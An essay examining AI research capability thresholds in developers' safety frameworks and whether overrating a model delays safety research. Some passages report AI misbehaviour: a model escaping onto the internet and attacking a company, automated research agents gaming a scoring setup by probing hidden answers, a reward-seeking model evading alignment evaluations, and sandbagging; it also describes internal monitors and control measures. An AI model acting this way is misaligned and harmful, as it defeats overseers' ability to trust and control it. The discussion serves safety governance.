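# When overestimating an AI system's research ability delays safety research

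## AI research thresholds and the two ways to misjudge a model

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do once a model has one. Several of these capabilities matter because outsiders could misuse them, for instance to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. Skill at AI research matters because a model with enough of it could speed up the development of more powerful models. A company that finds its own model has reached that point may restrict how its staff use it, including those who work on AI safety. If the company has overestimated the model, the restriction may delay safety research without averting any danger.

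AI R&D capability is a model's ability to carry out or speed up the research and engineering that produces new AI models. A model with modest capability can write code and run experiments that a person has planned. The most advanced form is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models does much of the work of building the next and progress compounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

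Developers use their models inside the company before releasing them to customers, a practice called internal deployment. A model is useful to its makers as soon as training yields a working version, but release has to wait for testing, safeguards and commercial planning. In the meantime, the company's own researchers have a better tool than their competitors can buy. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has told investors it uses AI systems to accelerate its research and development, and that this could let it build models faster than it can develop and test safety measures. Most dangerous capabilities become a concern at release, but the ability to do AI research can be a concern earlier, because an unreleased model can still help train its successor.

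### The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets an AI research threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

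Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9² = 81, so doubling the rate means a gain of about 81 in one year, not 18. AI tools that made every researcher twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling research input does not necessarily double progress.

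Anthropic clarified the threshold's wording in April 2026 after readers found the first version unclear. It revised the wording again in July to address a case in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but some other factor slows it by as much, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, since a flat trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. A model can therefore contribute a great deal to AI research and still fall below the threshold. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

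The words "or expect" have already made a difference. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report that accompanies a model), dated one day earlier, it had judged that this model fell short, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both judgements can be true, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

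OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. A model can meet the Critical level through either a leading indicator, which is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a lagging one. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that equivalent progress took about twenty weeks in 2024.

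In the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critic complains that OpenAI offers no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. This seems right, and it matters because the leading indicator is the one that could give a warning in time. OpenAI may also replace the definitions, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

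Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two "critical capability levels" for machine learning R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google attaches no number to "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google may judge these levels partly by its own recent progress, as well as by test scores, because it thinks outside groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into machine learning R&D than it does.

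All three companies ask whether a model could replace researchers and whether progress has sped up, but they differ on how much speed-up they require. Suppose a developer now advances three times as fast as it did in 2024, plausibly because of AI tools. If 2024 was also its best sustained pace without much help from AI, it has passed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. It is still well short of OpenAI's fivefold lagging indicator for Critical, and it is unclear whether it meets Google's standard. A company can overestimate or underestimate a model only relative to a particular threshold, so a finding that is correct under one framework could be wrong under another.

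Autonomous replication is separate from the abilities these thresholds cover. It concerns whether a model can survive outside its developer's control by copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring the money and computing power to keep running. A model might be an excellent research engineer on company servers but very bad at replicating itself, or the reverse. OpenAI lists replication separately under "research categories", for risks whose threat models it considers too immature for full tracking. Anthropic once had a replication threshold that triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint for further evaluation, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not warrant those safeguards.

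### False positives, false negatives and precaution

A designation is a developer's formal finding that a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and a new model actually multiplies the pace by 1.8. The company doesn't know the true figure, but it estimates from test results, staff surveys and a short record of recent progress that the multiple is between 1.5 and 2.3. If it treats the model as past the threshold, the result is a false positive, or over-designation. If the true multiple were instead 2.1 and the company, with the same evidence, treated the model as below the threshold, the result would be a false negative, or missed designation.

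A developer makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule out a capability that no one has demonstrated. With 2 inside the estimated range, a cautious company would designate both the 1.8 model and the 2.1 model, because it could not tell at the time which one it had. The 1.8 designation would be a false positive, and the 2.1 designation would be correct. Both would be precautionary, since the term describes the grounds for a decision and not how it turned out.

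One real case involves cyberattack skills rather than AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After gathering more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. If the later tests had shown otherwise, the August finding would have been a false positive that lasted a few weeks. Anthropic's November finding fits the definition less closely, since it depends more on what future models will do than on doubt about a present one. It carries a similar risk of error, because the forecast could be wrong.

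Some of the rules are deliberately cautious. Anthropic needs only to find it plausible that automation explains a doubling. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that it has warning before a model reaches them. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If it suspects sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test), it may replace the measured result with a conservative upper bound. These rules make a missed designation less likely, but the upper bound in particular will sometimes place a model above a threshold it has not reached.

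Companies also have an incentive to underestimate a model's research ability, because they make the finding themselves and a designation can delay their work and cost them money. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders weighs the test results alongside other evidence and sends its recommendation to top management. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

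Outsiders have alleged that developers failed to recognise when models crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity when news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had a lot to explain about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the AI research threshold.

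### Who pays for a false positive

The usual view is that a missed designation is much worse than a false positive. A false positive costs the company some revenue and perhaps some ground to competitors, and the company can lift the restriction when better evidence comes in. The harm from a missed designation grows, because the company uses the model to build a stronger one, uses that to build the next, and has less time at each step to notice what is happening. Developers make this second part of the argument themselves. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration could bring new risks faster than its oversight could identify them, including risks to human control of the system. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. UA.News reports that Anthropic has also admitted to investors that it did not always recognise past accelerations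 promptly and may fail to do so again. On this view, a company should be willing to designate a model on fairly thin evidence, because losing a quarter's sales is much less serious than losing human control of AI.

The reply is that the company may not be the only one to pay. It takes four premises:

1. A designation restricts the internal use of the model.
2. The newest models speed up safety research, meaning alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and security.
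3. A false positive therefore slows safety research.
4. Researchers cannot make up the lost work before dangerous capability arrives.

No single paper appears to make this whole argument. This version combines points that several authors make separately, mostly while discussing other topics.

How much research a company loses by overrating a model depends on the rating. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Critical finding can halt further development, while a High finding in self-improvement requires only security controls. A company that wrongly rates a model High in self-improvement might therefore lose very little research.

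OpenAI has endorsed something close to premise two. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a September 2026 proposal for international standards, argued that automated research could strengthen alignment research. According to the same report, OpenAI also warned that people could lose practical control of AI development if they could no longer understand the research they were overseeing. These are expectations rather than measurements. The premise should also specify the newest model, because safety researchers who lose access to it may still have the previous one, in which case they lose only the difference between the two.

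A false positive means the model is less capable than the company feared. If it falls far short of the threshold, it probably would not have added much to safety research, so little is lost by withholding it. The false positives that delay safety research the most should be the near misses, like the 1.8 model above, which are also the cases where a company can most easily justify caution.

Premise three follows from the first two only if the restriction applies to safety teams, which a company could exempt. A correct designation slows safety research by the same mechanism as a false positive, but with a false positive the company gets no protection from this danger in return.

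The argument depends most on premise four. A restriction that slows capabilities research (work meant to make models more capable) as much as it slows safety research may also delay the dangerous capability, giving safety researchers extra time to catch up. The loss is permanent only if the danger comes from somewhere the restriction does not slow enough. That could be capabilities work inside the same company that continues with older models or, more obviously, another developer.

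Anthropic comes closest to stating this in the introduction to its policy, where it argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on, the least careful companies would set the pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". The passage is about pauses in general, not mistaken designations, and Anthropic adds that the situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic also gives this argument as its reason for declining to bind itself to stricter rules than its competitors follow, which is a reason to check the claim against evidence.

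## What a designation restricts inside a company

At the largest developers, a designation often doesn't restrict the internal use of a model, contrary to the argument's first premise. It gives the company duties, such as guarding the model more closely or writing a report on its risks, and most of these let researchers keep using the model. How much safety research a false positive delays depends on which duties apply.

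### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model its framework covers, including agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a substantial advance. For each test, it chooses beforehand a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then weighs the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer look, for instance by outside experts.

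If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report pairing a safeguard with each way the model could cause severe harm and estimating the remaining risk. The group then recommends going ahead, testing the safeguards further or changing them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and does not have to wait for the group's recommendation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

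A precautionary designation can burden OpenAI before anyone makes it, because the company starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It could cite that as a reason to spare safety research, although OpenAI doesn't mention safety research in this context.

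At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) make the decision when they approve a Risk Report, the company's regular public account of the dangers its models pose. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

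Suppose an interpretability researcher has been using a new model for a month when her company designates it. She may need new approval to access the model's weights, and software may start monitoring her use of it. She may have to wait while colleagues write a safety argument, or her team may be removed from the list of permitted users. The company may also stop developing the model altogether. These are five kinds of restriction, and they differ greatly in how much they disrupt her work.

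### Five kinds of restriction and their cost to safety research

The useful measure is retained speed, which is how fast a kind of research moves under a restriction as a share of its speed without one. No developer has published this figure for its safety teams, so most of what follows is an estimate from how the restrictions work.

**Security of the weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. For models rated High, OpenAI requires strictly limited access, strong authentication and regular audits, and it may require additional approvals. A researcher who uses the model through a chat window or a coding tool would barely notice. Interpretability research is affected more because it often requires direct access to the weights, but even those researchers would probably only wait some days for permission and then face a persistent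 nuisance. If a model was rated High by mistake but came close to the threshold, the next model will probably cross it anyway, so the company has mostly just introduced the security measures one generation early.

The best evidence of the burden a designation imposes comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company now applies to its strongest models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI already required this for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) and for evaluations that involved tools. When it decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra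 with tools, which would include a researcher having the model write and run code.

OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If a safety team's fixed budget must cover both the model and the monitoring, 100/120 of that budget, or about 83%, is left for research. The team's retained speed would then be about 0.83 if its progress depended entirely on that computing power, and higher if people's time was the bottleneck or if the company covered the monitoring from another budget.

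False alarms add further delays. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's separate monitor for long-running sessions is less strict. It can pause the work and alert the user, who may continue after checking that the alarm was false. Safety researchers will probably set off more alarms than most of their colleagues, because part of their job is to provoke deception and rule-breaking to study them.

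Writing a risk case, a careful argument that a model is safe, takes time, and much of that time probably comes from people who would otherwise be doing safety research. Everyone else loses almost nothing if the company can keep using the model during the writing, but if the case must be finished first, they lose however long the writing and review take.

Anthropic's rule is of the first sort. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed, but it doesn't have to withdraw the model in the meantime. OpenAI has moved towards the second sort. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That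 condition would delay training the next model more than using the present one, and it would apply with or without a designation.

A designation can limit who may use the model, and for what. A safety team that stays on the list of permitted users keeps its full speed, but one that is left off has to use an older model. Suppose the new model lets the team work three times as fast as it would unaided, and the previous model twice as fast. Losing the new model then reduces the team to two-thirds of its speed. The slowdown depends almost entirely on how the company draws up the list.

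**A halt to development.** The company stops training the model and may stop work on its successors. If staff can still use the latest version, much safety research can continue, although work that requires training the model in a new way would have to stop. If the halt also covers use, no safety team can use the model, just like the team that was left off the list. The argument about false positives depends most on this restriction, because it affects safety researchers by default.

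### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

Once a model reaches the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by the models themselves;
- assess systematically how its models tend to behave, partly with interpretability tools;
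- improve its own search for weaknesses in its public safeguards until it beats the outsiders who hunt for them in its bug bounty programme;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this and have at least one independent outside party review them.

None of these duties stops an employee from using the model or restricts what the employee may use it for, so a mistaken designation does not delay safety research inside the company. It might even produce more, because the third duty consists largely of safety research and the first consists of security research. The main burdens are monitoring and paperwork.

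For the industry as a whole, Anthropic goes further and recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks this will probably take an internal usage policy and strong controls on what staff can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation makes no separate provision for safety research, but the controls are meant to prevent misuse, and a sensible usage policy would presumably permit alignment work. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

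Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If it could not put those safeguards in place at once, it had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. A company that follows such a rule and overrates a model may have to stop and build protections it doesn't need. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, citing the competitive reason already described. In April it clarified that it might still choose to pause.

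A conditional version of the pledge remains in an appendix to Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet. The first requires confidence about what competitors are about to build, and the second requires good safety evidence from all of those with such a model.

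Under Anthropic's definition, a model is highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. The November 2026 finding was about the company's overall progress, not a single model, so it's unclear whether any current model is highly capable. The conditional delays and the strictest requirement for outside review both depend on the answer.

OpenAI's rules depend on the level. A High rating in self-improvement requires the security controls already mentioned, and a separate part of OpenAI's framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in any tracked category. Researchers may still use the model, so the premise is false at this level too. OpenAI is stricter about a High rating in cybersecurity, which requires working safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This is odd because the danger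 from AI research begins with internal use.

The case that overestimating a system delays safety research is much stronger at the Critical level. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement has no exemption for safety research, and it is unclear whether staff must also stop using the version they already have. The relevant section's heading refers to increasing safeguards "before internal use and further development", which suggests that use should wait too, but the text below it discusses only safeguards during development.

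The Astra case suggests how OpenAI might interpret the rule, though it concerned cyber capability and followed soon after a serious security incident. According to OpenAI, after it found in August that Astra might be Critical, some training and evaluation continued because it already met new standards for isolating the model from the internet and from other internal systems. Many other workloads, including safety and alignment work, stayed on hold until engineers could move them to secure environments. OpenAI moved the safety and alignment workloads first.

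Some of OpenAI's safeguards now apply at every stage of a model's life, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal deployment. If monitoring is already routine, a mistaken designation adds less monitoring.

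Google calls mainly for securing model weights at its two levels for machine learning R&D, with tighter controls at the automation level than at the acceleration level. In September 2025, it revised its framework to extend safety case reviews, which it had previously applied to public releases, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach these levels. A review could delay researchers' access to a model, so the premise is partly true at Google. The revision set no separate rule for safety teams, but a team's use of a model for a few experiments may not count as "large-scale" deployment.

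### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on large developers. They must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to protect its weights, and their reports to the regulator should explain how they use the model to develop or evaluate other models. Both sets of duties consist of security measures and written risk assessments, and neither includes a general ban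 on using a model for AI research.

These duties also do not depend on a company's own designation, so overrating a model's research ability does not change them. Both SB 53 and the AI Act treat the computing power used to train a model as a marker of whether it deserves scrutiny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements, relies on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike its Preparedness Framework.

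### Three proposals that would go further

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) recommends four safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI research. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as those processes become automated. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks. And their security should be good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

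The recommendations don't exempt safety research, but an exemption is hardly necessary because none of them bars a researcher from using a model. The first could still slow a safety team down. If agents run a thousand alignment experiments overnight and the results shape how the company trains its next model, someone has to understand those results before the company relies on them. The team would be limited by how fast people can read and check the results, and this would be equally true if the designation were correct.

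*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) focuses on internal deployment. It comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and proposes oversight bodies inside the company, limited disclosure to outsiders such as governments, and internal usage policies that specify who may use a system and for what purposes. Usage policies are the fourth kind of restriction, and they could do serious damage to safety research or none, depending on how the company decides who gets access. A policy based on purpose could let an alignment team keep using a model that capabilities teams no longer could, while one based on seniority or security clearance might unintentionally exclude most of the company's alignment researchers.

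The first premise holds best under the proposal in Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that Davidson describes as rough. Davidson treats AI as very dangerous once it could triple the pace of a developer's software progress, meaning improvement from better algorithms, data and tools without extra computing power. Davidson recommends that developers pause well before that point, at either of two warning signs, unless they already have strong protective measures.

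The first sign is three years of progress, measured at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, with AI plausibly the cause. For example, if the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve every year, the sign would be an eightfold (2³) fall within 18 months. The second sign is that AI can do many AI research tasks by itself, perhaps five out of a set of ten. Davidson wants this test to be so cautious that a model that fails it is very unlikely to be able to triple the pace of progress. The proposal therefore accepts that some models will pass the test without being able to do so.

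The protective measures include security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, enough alignment and monitoring to keep a misaligned model from corrupting the development of its successors, and a responsible third party that signs off on the most important decisions. A developer without these measures would have to pause, and Davidson makes no exception for safety research.

Davidson also considers what a developer should do if a model passes the test but the company suspects a false positive because it doubts that the model could speed up progress. The company could pause development, give a few employees access to the model, and measure its effect on their productivity with a randomised trial and a survey. If it then went ahead, it would reconsider the decision every month for six months. This is a reasonable way to check for a false positive, but most of the company's safety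 researchers would presumably have to work without the model during the trial, unless the company chose them as its subjects.

Among the measures for continuing past the warning signs, Davidson does suggest one that favors safety research. Developers would commit to using, for example, more than twice as much of their internal inference computing power (used to run models rather than train them) for alignment as for improving capabilities. Davidson is less sure of this measure than of any other, partly because alignment work may be hard to separate from other work. It would also come too late to help safety researchers during the pause.

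## How much the newest models speed up safety research

When a company takes a model away, the effect on safety researchers depends on how they were using it. They may use a new model as a tool to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. They may also study the model itself, to find out whether it deceives users or whether a training method makes it safer. The previous model can partly replace the newest one as a tool, but not as an object of study, because tests on the old model can't establish how the new one behaves.

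Losing access to a badly overrated model would barely slow safety researchers who use it as a tool, but it would also keep them from studying the model. Someone has to check how it behaves, since the company may still plan to release it or build on it. The harm from not being able to study the model therefore doesn't shrink as the overestimate grows.

### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

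The main reason to use models for safety research is that there are few alignment researchers and they work slowly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and that there may be little time to do it. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, safe access to better AI speeds up safety work. If the first loop accelerates while safety work still depends on the pace of human researchers, he thinks they probably won't have enough time, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold capabilities back.

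Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from the researcher Jan Leike. This is AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence directly could build the MVP first and get there faster with its help. The MVP might also be achievable when building an aligned superintelligence directly isn't.

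He expects some alignment research to be much easier to automate than the rest because people can check it more easily. They can test an experimental result or a proof by established methods. For conceptual questions, such as what an experiment implies about a much more capable system, they mostly have to think the question through, and he considers humanity's record at that much weaker. He hopes AI systems will first do a great deal of the experimental work, including work on better ways to check conceptual research.

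If he is right, a month without a good automated researcher could lose safety research far more than a month of human work. But no one has an alignment MVP yet, so the current loss depends on what today's models can do.

### What automated researchers achieved in two Anthropic experiments

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stood in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on the correct answers, a method that takes the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of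 the 20 points and scores 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean the agents made research four times as fast, because they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

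The methods only partly carried over to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and found no improvement beyond noise.

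The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It says the experiment doesn't mean its models are "general-purpose alignment scientists", because the problem had a single objective score and most alignment problems don't.

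The second experiment, from August 2026, was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

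On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The best methods closed these shares:

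| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
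| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents to check that the agents hadn't just learned to pass particular tests. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some methods may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, and the check for lost capability was too coarse to rule out drops of that size.

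To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

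Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and the human researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. I put more weight on a second test, in which thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents may therefore not need expert guidance on problems of this kind.

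An agent was also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid its human researchers. But all of these results concern failures that someone already knows how to measure, and another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Studying a new model with an older tool

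In one part of the August study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index and the Opus version scored 158, so the model doing the research was slightly less capable than the model being studied. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The score comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and it covers only the ten failures.

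The result suggests that safety researchers could often manage with the previous model, at least when the gap between the two is this small. But running the experiment required access to the new model.

Smaller or older models can sometimes stand in for a new one. Most of the fixes in the August study still worked on larger models, but the April method gave no clear gain on Sonnet 4. Other problems may not be visible in older models. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker ones to be worth measuring.

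Even tests run on a new model itself can miss misalignment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a reward-seeking model at Anthropic known as "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Researchers had to put that particular model in the simulation to discover this tendency.

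### Research without a score to improve

Both Anthropic experiments gave the agents a number to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems without such a number. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question, from a paper by the UK AI Security Institute and others, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for GPUs and full access to the web.

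The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas that resembled the authors' and had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken GPU servers.

The agents had much more trouble with judgement. They dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and wrote up the negative results as findings. The personas agent had set aside about two days for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept going in the same direction. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

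Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, the verdicts weren't borderline. A repeat of the tabular-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, although this agent found better data.

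This suggests that current models speed up a safety project most when a person has already decided what to measure. A restriction on using them would then slow research only a little when the hard part is deciding what to measure, and more when the hard part is running and refining the experiments.

### Interpretability and security

There is less evidence for interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of them corresponding to recognisable concepts. Each agent had to search 131,072 features for the one that best matched a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The score averaged measures of how strongly the feature responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar text, and how far amplifying it pushed the model's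 output towards the concept.

Features chosen by experts scored 85.56, and the best agent, running on Kimi K3, scored 65.82. The agents came close to the experts at telling concepts apart but did far worse at changing the model's output, where the top agent score was 31.47 and the experts scored 57.75. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

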